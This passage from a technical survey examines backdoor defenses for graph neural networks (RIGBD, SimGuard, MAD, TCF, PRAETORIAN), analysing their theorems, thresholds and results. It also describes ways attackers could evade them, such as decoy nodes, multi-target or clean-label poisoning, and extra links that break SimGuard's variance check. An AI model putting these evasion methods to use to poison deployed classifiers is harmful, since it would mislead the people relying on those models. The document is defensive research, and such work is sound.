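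More attachment edges help the attacker further. With $m$ of them, the expected number of rounds that drop them all is $K\beta^m$. For three edges this is 2.5, and about 7 percent of such triggers would not be fully detached in any round. A three-node trigger could easily use three attachment edges, one per node. The defender could respond with more rounds, which take little extra compute. Zhang and colleagues tested two edges but report no results for three or more.

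These counts are slightly too high for nodes with few neighbors. If a round removes all of a node's neighbors, RIGBD cancels the round for that node and restores them, because the model would otherwise have nothing to go on. For a node with $d$ honest neighbors and one trigger edge, the probability of a round in which the trigger is absent and the node still has a neighbor is

$$\beta\,(1-\beta^{d}).$$

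With β = 0.5 and K = 20, this gives 8.75 useful rounds for a poisoned node with three honest neighbors, 5 for a node with one, and none for a node whose only neighbor is the trigger. A node with no honest neighbors can score highly only through changes further away in the graph, so isolated nodes would be a good choice for an attacker.

The first version of the paper doesn't mention this rule, but its results on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv are almost all identical to those in the final version. Either the code already included the rule or Zhang and colleagues did not rerun most of these tests.

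### Why detection leaves out a node's own features

An ordinary GCN includes each node in its own sum through a self-connection. For detection, RIGBD uses a GCN without these connections, so each layer becomes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),$$

with $A$ in place of $A+I$.

Self-connections can distort the scores because random dropping removes a node's neighbors but never the node itself. For example, a clean node might have the value 5 and four neighbors with the value 0. With a self-connection, the average is 5/5 = 1. If two neighbors are dropped, it rises to 5/3 ≈ 1.7 even though nothing suspicious was attached, because the node's own value counts for more when fewer neighbors are left. Without a self-connection, the average is 0 before and after. If self-connections were kept, clean nodes that differ from their neighbors would get high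 scores and hide the poisoned ones.

Poisoned nodes should still be detectable when the node's own features are left out. An attacker needs a trigger that works on many different targets, so it has to override whatever features the target has. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the backdoor to work with or without those features as long as the trigger is attached. The final classifier can use self-connections again, since a paper's own words help classify it.

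Because the formula leaves out self-connections, information in the two-layer model travels exactly two steps, and a node's prediction depends on the neighbors of its neighbors. These include the node itself, so its own features partly come back. But the features of a trigger node whose only neighbor is its target never reach that target, because they are only one step away.

In a test with one-node UGBA triggers, RIGBD found 83.9 percent of the poisoned nodes on Cora and between 92 and 99 percent on three other graphs, although the formula implies that such triggers should be hard to detect. The code may differ from the formula, or the extra edge may affect the model indirectly.

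### What the three theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues say their method is theoretically guaranteed to find poisoned nodes with high precision. They prove three theorems, assuming that a node's features are drawn at random from a distribution that depends on its label, that the features are independent of each other, and that no feature exceeds a bound $B$.

**Theorem 1** concerns the output $h_i$ of one layer for a clean node, before the nonlinearity. If $h_i^k$ is the same output after random dropping, then

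$$\mathbb{E}[h_i^k]=\mathbb{E}[h_i].$$

The argument is that each neighbor survives with probability $1-\beta$, while the degrees that the layer divides by also shrink by a factor of $1-\beta$, so the two effects cancel. This treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which isn't valid in general. But for a plain average over neighbors, the result is exact whenever at least one neighbor remains, because every neighbor is equally likely to survive.

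The same reasoning applies to a poisoned node. In the toy model, the average over the node's neighbors is 1.5 with the trigger, and its expected value after random dropping is also 1.5. In any one round, the average is −1 without the trigger and higher with it. Theorem 1 therefore can't be used to separate poisoned nodes from clean ones. They differ in how far the output moves in individual rounds.

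**Theorem 2** limits that movement for clean nodes:

$$P\big(\lVert h_i^k-\mathbb{E}[h_i]\rVert_2\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2M\exp\left(-\frac{\deg(i)_k\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right).$$

Here $\deg(i)_k$ is the number of neighbors node $i$ still has in round $k$, $M$ is the number of features, and $\rho$ is the largest singular value of the layer's weights, which limits how much the layer can stretch a vector. The bound is smaller for nodes with more neighbors, because an average over many values depends less on any one of them.

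The bound is far too loose to be useful on these graphs. The largest distance that the assumptions allow is $2\rho B\sqrt{M}$. If $t$ is a tenth of that, the right-hand side becomes

$$2M\,e^{-\deg(i)_k/50}.$$

This bound is on a probability, so it gives no information when it is above 1. On Cora, with 1,433 features, it falls below 1 only when a node has about 400 neighbors left. On OGB-arxiv, with 128 features, the threshold is about 280 neighbors. The average Cora node has four links, so about two remain after a round at β = 0.5. With two neighbors left on Cora, the bound stays above 1 even at the largest possible distance.

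**Theorem 3** states the count given above, that if a single edge joins the trigger to its target, the expected number of rounds that remove the edge is $K\beta$. This is correct if we ignore the cancellation rule for nodes that lose all their neighbors. But it covers only how often the edge is removed. The claim that each removal causes a large change in the prediction comes from experiments. None of the three theorems proves that poisoned nodes score higher than clean ones.

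The measurements are better evidence than the theorems, and they cover nodes with few neighbors, a case Theorem 2 doesn't settle. Zhang and colleagues planted UGBA triggers in nine graphs and compared the average score of poisoned nodes to that of clean nodes with one, two or three neighbors, using K = 10 and β = 0.5. The table shows six of the nine. In Wisconsin and Texas, as in Flickr, linked nodes often have different labels.

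| Graph | Clean, 1 neighbor | Clean, 2 neighbors | Clean, 3 neighbors | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 12.70 |
| Pubmed | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 10.67 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 10.67 |
| Flickr | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.56 |
| Wisconsin | 0.64 | 1.94 | 1.48 | 6.08 |
| Texas | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 4.10 |

On Cora, poisoned nodes score about 19 times as high as clean nodes with two neighbors. On Texas the ratio is less than 3, so RIGBD has a smaller margin for telling them apart. Clean nodes with one neighbor score lower than those with two, probably because the cancellation rule prevents a node from losing its only neighbor.

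These are averages, but the next step of the method depends on the most extreme scores. A few clean nodes with very high scores would hardly change the averages but could still mislead the defender.

### From scores to flagged nodes

The defender doesn't know the target class or the number of poisoned nodes. RIGBD estimates both from the ranking:

1. Sort the labeled nodes by score, highest first.
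2. Take the label of the top node as the target class.
3. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have some other label.
4. Set the threshold τ to the score of the first of those two, and flag every node above it.

Suppose the target class is 0 and the labels in order are 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 2. The lone 3 doesn't stop the search, but the 5 and the 2 do. τ is therefore the score of the node labeled 5, and RIGBD flags the six nodes above it. As the rule is written, these include the clean node labeled 3.

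The rule has an advantage over the filters of 2023 and 2024, which remove a fixed share of edges or nodes whether or not there is a backdoor. On a clean graph, the labels at the top of the list should be mixed, so the search stops early. If each node has probability $q$ of having a label other than the top node's, independently of the rest, the expected number of flagged nodes is

$$\frac{1+q}{q^2}-1.$$

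This is about 1.5 nodes with seven equally common classes, as in an idealized Cora, and 2.75 nodes with three. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who trained on graphs without a backdoor and found that RIGBD's accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points below an ordinary GCN's.

The same formula shows that the search can run too long when classes are unequal in size. In a fraud-detection graph where 90 percent of the labeled accounts are genuine, $q$ is 0.1 for the label "genuine", and the search would pass through about 109 honest accounts before it found two fraudulent ones in a row. An attacker would probably target the label "genuine", so the search would tend to continue well past the poisoned nodes. The final training would then lower the model's confidence in the correct label of many honest accounts.

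The choice of target class also depends on one node, the one with the highest score. If that node is clean and labeled 3, the search starts with the wrong class and stops immediately when it next reaches the poisoned nodes, which are labeled 0. RIGBD then flags only the clean node and trains on all the poisoned ones as usual.

An attacker could cause this on purpose by planting one or two decoys with a different label and an especially strong trigger. The paper doesn't test such an attack. A defender could guard against it by searching for groups of high-scoring nodes with the same label instead of relying on the top node alone.

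### Why deleting the poisoned nodes is not enough

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why deleting the suspected nodes and training an ordinary model on the rest often fails.

Some triggers work even when the model has no backdoor. In one experiment, every trigger was removed from a training graph that DPGBA had poisoned, a two-layer GCN was trained on the clean graph, and DPGBA triggers were attached to the test nodes. Removing every trigger is the best result that deletion could achieve.

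| Graph | ASR on the clean model | Chance (one over the number of classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 34.72% | 14.29% |
| OGB-arxiv | 5.4% | 2.5% |

On Cora, a third of the triggered nodes still end up in the target class, because DPGBA makes them resemble its members.

Because classes differ in size, the share of nodes that the clean model assigns to the target class without any trigger would be a better baseline than one over the number of classes. The effect on Cora is probably too large for class size to explain. On OGB-arxiv, though, perfect deletion would have left the attack with a success rate of only 5.4 percent, which many defenders would accept.

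The second reason is that detectors miss some poisoned nodes, and this matters more on OGB-arxiv. Zhang and colleagues weakened their detector there by running only two rounds and dropping 10 percent of the edges in each. The weakened detector found about 17.4 percent of the 565 poisoned nodes. After those were deleted and the model was trained normally, DPGBA still had a success rate of around 80 percent. That isn't surprising, because about 467 poisoned nodes remained, and in 2023 UGBA needed only 160 on this graph to succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

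Retraining against the target class with the same 17.4 percent reduced the attack's success rate to 1.86 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the detector having found the most effective triggers, so that suppressing those also suppressed the weaker ones.

The poisoned nodes that the detector found were probably close to a random sample, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's. Two rounds at β = 0.1 drop a given attachment edge at least once with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$, and the detector found 17.4 percent of the poisoned nodes, nearly all that it could have found. If so, the retraining works even better than the paper's explanation suggests, because a random sixth of the poisoned nodes is enough to teach the model to resist the trigger.

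*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, a later defense paper, also found deletion inadequate. It uses a different detector, which found about 95 percent of the poisoned nodes on average, but removing what it found and retraining normally still left an average ASR of 66.07 percent over four attacks and four graphs. The method worked only with retraining similar to the earlier defense's. The detector found every poisoned node and trigger node in some of these tests, so missed nodes can't fully explain the high ASR. GTA's and UGBA's triggers may also fool clean models, a possibility Zhang and colleagues did not test.

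### Retraining against the target class

RIGBD leaves the flagged nodes in the graph with their triggers attached and uses them as counterexamples. Let $F$ be the set of flagged nodes, $R$ the rest of the labeled nodes and $y_t$ the inferred target class, and write $P(c\mid v)$ for the probability that the new model gives to class $c$ for node $v$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{v\in F}\log P(y_t\mid v)\;-\;\sum_{v\in R}\log P(y_v\mid v),$$

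where $y_v$ is the label of node $v$ in the training data. The second sum, with its minus sign, is ordinary training on the remaining nodes. The first has the opposite sign, so it rewards the model for moving flagged nodes away from the target class. A flagged node contributes −0.11 to the total at a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.01.

A model trained this way has to learn some difference between a node that belongs to the target class and a node with a trigger that imitates it. Undetected poisoned nodes still teach the model to link the trigger to the target class, because the second sum includes them with their false labels. But their triggers come from the same generator as those on the detected nodes, so what the model learns from the detected nodes largely applies to them too.

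This also lets RIGBD's final model classify new nodes at test time without filtering the graph first. Prune and OD have to detach the triggers from those nodes before the model classifies them.

The first sum has no minimum, because the logarithm of the probability decreases without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep pushing the probability down, and how strongly the model ends up avoiding the target class depends partly on when training stops. The paper gives no stopping rule beyond training until convergence.

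The objective also specifies only which label to avoid, not which label is correct. A model that learned to avoid it too strongly would treat the trigger as evidence against the target class, even for nodes that belong to that class. In the fraud example, an attacker could then attach a trigger to a competitor's genuine account to make the model classify it as fraudulent.

RIGBD's results on Pubmed suggest that this problem occurs in practice. The ASR there is at most 0.03 percent, but models that had apparently lost their backdoor under Prune+LD still assigned about 22 percent of triggered nodes to class 0, many of them probably correctly. Unless Zhang and colleagues excluded target-class nodes from the test, their model must have misclassified those nodes.

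### Results on six graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the four usual graphs, the citation graph Citeseer, and Physics, a network of 34,493 researchers with links between coauthors. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time. With RIGBD, no attack succeeded more than 0.34 percent of the time on any of the six graphs.

The table shows the results for DPGBA in percent. Recall is the share of poisoned nodes that RIGBD flagged, and precision is the share of flagged nodes that were poisoned.

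| Graph | No defense | Prune | OD | RIGBD | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.72 | 91.82 | 94.33 | 0.01 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Citeseer | 100.00 | 94.80 | 98.42 | 0.33 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Pubmed | 98.63 | 88.64 | 91.32 | 0.03 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| Physics | 100.00 | 94.27 | 98.72 | 0.21 | 96.8 | 99.2 |
| Flickr | 90.79 | 88.96 | 90.42 | 0.00 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.63 | 90.47 | 93.30 | 0.00 | 90.5 | 93.9 |

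The Prune column is not a like-for-like comparison. Its success rates for GTA and UGBA on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv match those of Dai and colleagues to two decimal places, even though Dai and colleagues poisoned only about a quarter as many nodes and averaged over three architectures. Zhang and colleagues seem to have taken these figures from the earlier paper. The Prune figures for DPGBA on the same graphs also match those that Zhang and Dai had already published. This does not affect RIGBD's own results.

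Two other methods in the comparison use parts of RIGBD's approach. Randomized smoothing also drops edges at random, but it takes a vote over the model's predictions on the resulting copies of the graph. The DPGBA attack still succeeded between 28 and 51 percent of the time against it. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a defense from image classification, also trains the model to unlearn suspicious examples. It finds them by how quickly the model learns them, and the defender has to decide in advance how many to isolate. Against ABL, DPGBA succeeded 86.72 percent of the time on Cora and 52.56 percent on OGB-arxiv. So neither random dropping nor unlearning alone accounts for RIGBD's results.

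On OGB-arxiv, recall and precision were 84.9 and 90.3 percent for GTA, 90.5 and 93.9 percent for DPGBA, and 95.6 and 96.3 percent for UGBA. The GTA figures mean that RIGBD flagged about 530 nodes, about 480 of them poisoned and 50 honest. Many of those 50 probably had the target label, because if 50 nodes with other labels had been scattered through the list, two would very likely have been adjacent and ended the search earlier. The model therefore learned to avoid the correct class for some honest papers, though clean accuracy didn't suffer in this test.

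Zhang and colleagues report 69.5 percent recall for GTA on Flickr, although they also write that recall always exceeds 80 percent. The ASR in that case was nevertheless 0.00 percent. With 240 DPGBA triggers on Pubmed, RIGBD found only 66.2 percent of the poisoned nodes and still reduced the ASR to 0.01 percent. These cases support the earlier finding that retraining doesn't need a complete list of poisoned nodes.

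Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of detection and retraining separately on OGB-arxiv by replacing each with a simpler alternative. When each trigger had one attachment edge, dropping edges one at a time worked about as well as dropping them at random. When each trigger had two and deletion replaced retraining, random dropping gave an ASR almost 40 points lower than dropping edges one at a time. Adding retraining to random dropping brought the ASR close to zero.

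RIGBD's settings matter little within a wide range. On OGB-arxiv, recall rose with the number of rounds and with β up to 0.7, then fell slightly at 0.9, where only a tenth of the edges remain in each round. RIGBD also worked with GAT and GraphSage as the final model, with attack success rates of at most 0.44 percent, although GAT ran out of memory on OGB-arxiv.

The detector was less reliable on three graphs where linked nodes mostly differ. Each graph had 20 poisoned nodes. Recall was 90 percent on Wisconsin, 80 percent on Texas and 70 percent on Cornell, and precision on Texas was only 70 percent. DPGBA's success rate still fell from more than 92 percent to below 4 percent on all three.

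### Attacks that break its assumptions

RIGBD searches for one target class, but an attacker can use several. *BadImplant* plants a backdoor with several target labels in a single model, though in models that classify whole graphs. Suppose an attacker splits the poisoned nodes in a node-classification task evenly between two target labels, and both groups score about equally. The ranking would then mix the two groups at random, with $q$ = 0.5, and the search would end after about five nodes on average. Even if all five helped suppress one trigger, the other target class would keep its backdoor.

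*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests a multi-target attack of this kind, but only against its own defense, which groups suspicious nodes by label and handles each group separately. RIGBD could use the same grouping.

A clean-label attack can also evade the test. RIGBD relies on a poisoned node's prediction changing when the trigger disappears, because the false label conflicts with everything else about the node. If the attacker poisons only nodes that belong to the target class, the model may assign them to that class with or without the trigger, so their scores stay low. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to attacks with false labels. Recall may also be lower in ordinary attacks that choose nodes at random, since some of those nodes will already have the target label.

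Later tests by other groups have produced conflicting results on how well RIGBD works, even against the attacks it was designed for. Pan and Chen report attack success rates below 15 percent for subgraph triggers on every graph they used. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* reports an average of 55.40 percent, with individual results from 0.00 to 95.88. In that paper, UGBA succeeds 0.00 percent of the time on Flickr and OGB-arxiv but more than 92 percent of the time on Cora and Pubmed.

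If RIGBD inferred the wrong target class, it would leave nearly every poisoned node in the ordinary training, which would produce such all-or-nothing results. The paper doesn't report which class RIGBD inferred, so this explanation is a guess.

The most basic assumption is that the attacker attaches the trigger with an edge. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that creating fake accounts is easier than changing real users' profiles. A feature trigger has no such edge, and Pan and Chen found that dropping edges around nodes with feature triggers changed the predictions for those nodes no more than it did for clean nodes.

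## 2025 to 2026: detectors that look for several signs of a trigger

An attacker who knows that the defender relies on one test can train triggers to pass it, as UGBA did with Prune and DPGBA with OD. From 2025 on, defenders combined several tests. Most of these tests detect traits that current trigger generators happen to produce. PRAETORIAN, from May 2026, instead looks for enough influence to change the target's prediction, which an attack supposedly can't do without.

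### SimGuard: triggers that resemble one another

SimGuard, the defense in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, compares triggers with each other. The triggers made by GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are similar within each attack, even though all three attacks generate a separate trigger for each target. On Cora, nearly all the trigger nodes attached by GTA had the same features, and so did nearly all those attached by DPGBA. UGBA's varied more but were still much more alike than clean nodes. The number of links per trigger node also hardly varied. On Pubmed, every attached trigger node had one link under GTA and UGBA, and three under DPGBA.

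This is probably a side effect of how the generators learn. Once a generator finds features that push nodes into the target class, its loss does not reward varying them. DPGBA's loss even rewards triggers that make the model represent triggered nodes similarly.

SimGuard works in five steps:

1. Group nodes with nearly identical features, using DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points.
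2. Flag a cluster if its nodes all have about the same number of links. This spares the dense clusters of clean nodes that occur in graphs like OGB-arxiv.
3. Train an autoencoder on the other nodes, and keep the nodes that it rebuilds best (a tenth of the graph) as a clean reference set.
4. Score every node by its average distance from the reference nodes, sort the scores, and flag all nodes above the largest gap.
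5. Train a small network to tell the flagged nodes from the reference nodes. Use it to delete trigger nodes from the training graph and from any later test graph.

The distance between two feature vectors $x$ and $y$ in step 4 is

$$\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert_1}{\lVert x\rVert_1+\lVert y\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $x$. In the earlier example, the clean nodes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.14 apart. The trigger node (6, 8) is 0.82 away from each of them, although its cosine similarity to the first is 1. So this step is really another outlier test, and it probably catches UGBA's triggers for the same reason that OD does.

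SimGuard also cleans the test graph because a trigger can fool a model that has no backdoor. The paper proves this for simplified GCNs that leave out the nonlinearity. For any target, some feature vector exists that lets a single injected node give the target the same output as a chosen member of the target class. With plain averaging the calculation is short. Suppose the target and its neighbors are $n$ nodes whose features sum to $S$, and the chosen node's average is $a$. The injected node then needs the features

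$$x=(n+1)\,a-S.$$

If four nodes are at −1 and the desired average is +1, then $x=9$, the trigger value in the first section's toy model. The proof doesn't limit the size of $x$, so the required node could be an obvious outlier.

The table shows the attack success rate under SimGuard in percent.

| Graph | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.78 | 0.87 |
| Citeseer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.56 |
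| Pubmed | 4.05 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 7.76 |
| Physics | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.79 |
| Flickr | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 86.08 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After the defense, SBA, GTA and UGBA have almost the same attack success rate on each graph. This suggests complete removal, as similar figures did for Prune+LD on Pubmed. If so, the 5.78 percent on Cora is the share of test nodes that a clean model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy on Cora was 84.44 percent after every attack, compared with 75.19 to 84.07 percent for the undefended models.

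SimGuard found every DPGBA trigger in the Flickr training graph, yet the attack's success rate barely fell, from 87.11 percent without a defense to 86.08 percent. For a similar test, the paper explains that the Flickr model assigns these nodes to the target class even without an attack. If the same is true here, the undefended 87.11 percent did not measure a backdoor. This would require the DPGBA tests to have used a different target class from the other three attacks, which would also explain why DPGBA's rates differ from theirs on most of the other graphs.

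The paper also reports how often a defense restores the prediction a node had before the attack. SimGuard does so for at least 95 percent of nodes in every test. A version of RIGBD that knows every poisoned node stops UGBA completely on Cora but restores only 15.86 percent of predictions. For retraining of this kind, the paper derives an expected recovery rate of

$$\frac{1-\rho}{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of attacked nodes that the model already assigned to the target class. The derivation assumes that retraining pushes nodes evenly toward all the other classes. Seven equally common classes give 14.3 percent, close to the measured value. The match may be a coincidence, though. GNNGuard also has a recovery rate of 15.86 percent against UGBA on Cora, where the attack succeeds every time, presumably because those nodes were in the target class to begin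 with.

Another experiment addresses a question left open in 2024, whether one set of triggers can get past both Prune and OD. Triggers trained with the constraints of both UGBA and DPGBA succeeded 95.65 percent of the time on Cora against each filter, but 0.87 percent of the time against SimGuard.

An attacker could try to evade SimGuard by making the triggers more varied. The paper tests this by adding a penalty for similarity between triggers, with a weight $\beta$ of 1, 25 or 50. On Pubmed and Physics, the attack's success rate under SimGuard stayed below 4 percent at every weight. On Cora, it was 5.7 percent at weights of 1 and 50, but at 50 the attack succeeded only 59.4 percent of the time even without a defense.

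At a weight of 25 on Cora, however, the attack succeeded 81.8 percent of the time despite SimGuard, and the paper doesn't discuss this result. The same table row lists a recovery rate of 94.8 percent, which contradicts the attack's success rate if a clean model assigns only about 6 percent of these nodes to the target class. Either the table contains an error or the attack works against SimGuard.

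The penalty also does not vary the number of links. SimGuard flags a cluster only if the variance of that number is below about 0.001. In a cluster of 160 trigger nodes with three links each, one extra link on one node raises the variance to 0.006. An attacker could therefore disable step 2 with very few extra links. SimGuard would then depend on the distance test in step 4, which in-distribution triggers are more likely to pass.

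### MAD: feature values, embeddings and confidence

In *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that distinguish even DPGBA's triggers from normal nodes. On Pubmed, many features had sharply different average values in trigger nodes and normal ones. This can happen because DPGBA trains its triggers to evade one particular detector, so they may still differ from normal nodes in statistics that the detector doesn't measure.

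Their defense, multidimensional anomaly detection (MAD), trains a GCN and a stand-in classifier on the poisoned graph and makes three checks:

- **Feature values.** MAD flags nodes whose feature values have an unusually large standard deviation.
- **Embeddings.** It flags edges whose two ends are far apart in the GCN's internal representation.
- **Class probabilities.** It flags nodes with unusually confident predictions, meaning a low entropy $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06, while 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61.

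On each check, MAD flags the most extreme 3 percent on Cora and Pubmed and 1 percent on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. It deletes the flagged edges, and the flagged nodes along with all their links.

Unlike the other papers so far, this one includes a clean-label attack, a version of UGBA without false labels. The table compares MAD with OD by success rate in percent. (The OD figures for DPGBA match those that Zhang and Dai had published, so they may not be new measurements.)

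| Graph | Clean-label UGBA, no defense | Clean-label UGBA, OD | Clean-label UGBA, MAD | DPGBA, OD | DPGBA, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.13 | 6.04 | 3.76 | 93.90 | 0.53 |
| Pubmed | 82.52 | 3.78 | 0.34 | 91.80 | 0.68 |
| Flickr | 99.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 94.80 | 0.00 |
| OGB-arxiv | 78.64 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 92.40 | 0.01 |

MAD also kept GTA and the ordinary UGBA at or below 3.76 percent, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. MAD's main advantage over OD is against DPGBA. OD stops the clean-label attack nearly as well as MAD does, which suggests that UGBA's outlying features make it detectable whatever the labels are.

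Zhao and colleagues also ran each check alone against DPGBA. Each drastically reduced the attack's success rate, and the highest remaining rate was about 15 percent, for the embedding check on OGB-arxiv. So the experiments don't really show that a defender needs all three checks against current attacks. Extra checks would matter most against an attacker who tries to evade them, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test that case.

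The thresholds are a bigger problem. Changing the entropy threshold moved DPGBA's success rate from more than 80 percent to less than 1 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest tuning the thresholds for each dataset, but a defender doesn't know the attack's success rate and so can't use it to tune them. Like OD, MAD deletes a fixed share of the graph even when the graph is clean. On Pubmed, its two node checks alone delete up to about 950 training nodes. Pan and Chen's 2026 defense gives suspicious nodes less weight in training instead of deleting them.

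### TCF: structure alone

*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Defense*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, introduces Topological Coarse-to-Fine (TCF), a three-stage method that looks for triggers without using features.

TCF screens nodes using three structural scores. The first is based on local spectral moments, which count short walks that start and end at the node. The second measures how rare the node's pattern of links is after one round of a standard procedure that labels nodes by their neighborhoods. The third measures how densely connected the node's immediate surroundings are. TCF turns the scores into p-values and combines them with a rule that controls the false-positive rate, the share of clean nodes flagged by mistake.

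TCF detects triggers with a classifier that learns to distinguish the surroundings of clean nodes from synthetic triggers. It builds these with two standard models of random networks, so it needs no examples of real attacks.

**Verification.** TCF removes a suspicious subgraph only if removing it changes the node's predicted class.

On Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, TCF typically lowered the success rates of three attacks to below 5 percent while maintaining clean accuracy.

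Controlling the false-positive rate is an advantage over a fixed quota, but screening alone would still flag many clean nodes. The training graph of OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so a 1 percent rate would produce about 1,350 false alarms, compared with 1,695 trigger nodes in the usual attack on that graph. The verification stage should discard most of the false alarms, since removing a few clean neighbors seldom changes a prediction. It will make mistakes on nodes whose correct prediction depends on a handful of neighbors.

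A structural test also has little evidence to use when a trigger is small. SimGuard's measurements on Pubmed show that GTA and UGBA attach trigger nodes that have no other links, and a node with one link is not unusual in a citation graph.

Related defenses use the model's behavior to choose what to remove. *E-SAGE* uses an explanation method to score each edge's importance to a prediction, and repeatedly removes edges with suspicious scores. For whole-graph classification, the 2024 defense MADE uses masked unlearning, which learns edge weights that suppress the trigger and keep the clean part of the graph.

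### PRAETORIAN: influence and correlation

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* presents PRAETORIAN, a defense based on how much influence a trigger needs. To change a node's predicted class, the trigger must outweigh the evidence from the node's own features and legitimate neighbors. An attacker can concentrate this influence in one or two powerful trigger nodes or spread it over several that act together. PRAETORIAN uses a separate score to detect each case.

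**External influence.** PRAETORIAN trains a classifier on the poisoned graph, hides the features of one node $i$, and runs the classifier again. The score is the average change in the predictions for the node's neighbors:

$$S_{ext}(i)=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_j,\bar p_j)+\mathrm{JS}(p_j,\bar p_j)\Big),$$

where $p_j$ and $\bar p_j$ are the predictions for neighbor $j$ before and after hiding node $i$. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that can't exceed a fixed maximum. RIGBD measures a similar change but gives the score to the poisoned node, whereas PRAETORIAN gives it to the suspected trigger node.

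**Internal correlation.** PRAETORIAN also trains an autoencoder that has to rebuild a node's hidden features from its surroundings. If $x_i$ holds the true features and $x_i'$ the rebuilt ones, the score is

$$S_{int}(i)=\frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\big)^{3}}.$$

A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and 0.9 gives a score of 1,000. PRAETORIAN treats nodes as suspicious when they are unusually easy to rebuild, whereas OD looks for nodes that are hard to rebuild. The reasoning is that the nodes of a trigger follow a distinctive, repeated pattern, so the autoencoder can predict one node from the others. The near-identical triggers that SimGuard detects should be even easier to predict.

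Each score misses attacks that the other one catches. The table gives success rates in percent for PRAETORIAN with one score or both.

| Attack and graph | Internal only | External only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Flickr | 60.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 95.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 54.40 | 4.08 | 3.67 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.16 | 99.06 | 0.05 |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 3.72 | 88.13 | 2.24 |
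| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.02 | 92.65 | 0.00 |

DPGBA links all its trigger nodes to each other, so hiding one changes little because the others maintain the effect. Dropping edges one at a time failed for the same reason in 2024. GTA often connects only one trigger node to the target, so there is no other trigger node to predict it from. The paper gives the same explanation for UGBA on both Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, but the OGB-arxiv results are reversed, with the internal score catching the attack and the external score missing it.

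### What the dilemma theorem proves

The paper supports the use of two scores with a theorem. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the model's output for the target when the attacker adds the set $S$ of trigger components. The paper splits the effect of the whole trigger $T$ into the separate effects of the components and everything that arises only from their combination:

$$\Delta(T)=EI(T)+IC(T).$$

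For example, suppose two trigger nodes each raise the target class's score by 1 when added alone, but raise it by a total of 5 when added together. The separate effects $EI$ add up to 2, and the interaction $IC$ is the remaining 3. By the theorem, if the total effect is at least $\Theta$, then $EI$ or $IC$ must be at least $\Theta/2$. This follows because two quantities below $\Theta/2$ can't add up to $\Theta$.

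The theorem is correct, but it doesn't prove the paper's claim that spreading influence over many weak nodes necessarily strengthens their interaction. Suppose ten trigger nodes each raise the score by 0.5 and don't interact. Their total effect is 5, all of it in $EI$, but a score computed one node at a time could miss all ten because no single node has an effect above 0.5.

The theorem also doesn't compare triggers with honest neighbors, which have influence too. $S_{int}$ measures how predictable a node's features are, not how trigger nodes interact in the target's prediction. The paper describes both scores as practical stand-ins for the quantities in the theorem, so the case for PRAETORIAN rests on its experiments.

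### From scores to a clean model

PRAETORIAN first runs its detection procedure with each score alone and counts the suspected poisoned nodes and trigger nodes. The product of the two counts becomes that score's weight in a combined score. With equal weights, DPGBA's success rate on Pubmed would be 9.55 percent instead of 2.24. PRAETORIAN then does the following:

1. Pass the combined scores along the edges, so that trigger nodes with high scores raise those of the training nodes they are attached to.
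2. Check whether the training nodes' scores fall into two separate groups. If they don't, stop and keep the ordinary model.
3. Put the cut-off at the largest gap among the top tenth of the scores.
4. Sort the nodes above the cut-off by label, and drop any label with fewer than five nodes.
5. If one label remains, treat it as the target class and continue down the ranking until several nodes in a row have other labels. If more than one remains, treat each as a separate target class.
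6. Search the surroundings of the suspected poisoned nodes for trigger nodes with similarly high scores.
7. Train a new model on the graph without the suspected nodes, while lowering its confidence in the target class on those nodes in the original graph.

The last step resembles the retraining that Zhang and colleagues introduced with RIGBD, but it covers trigger nodes as well as poisoned ones. Retraining on the poisoned nodes alone worked less well.

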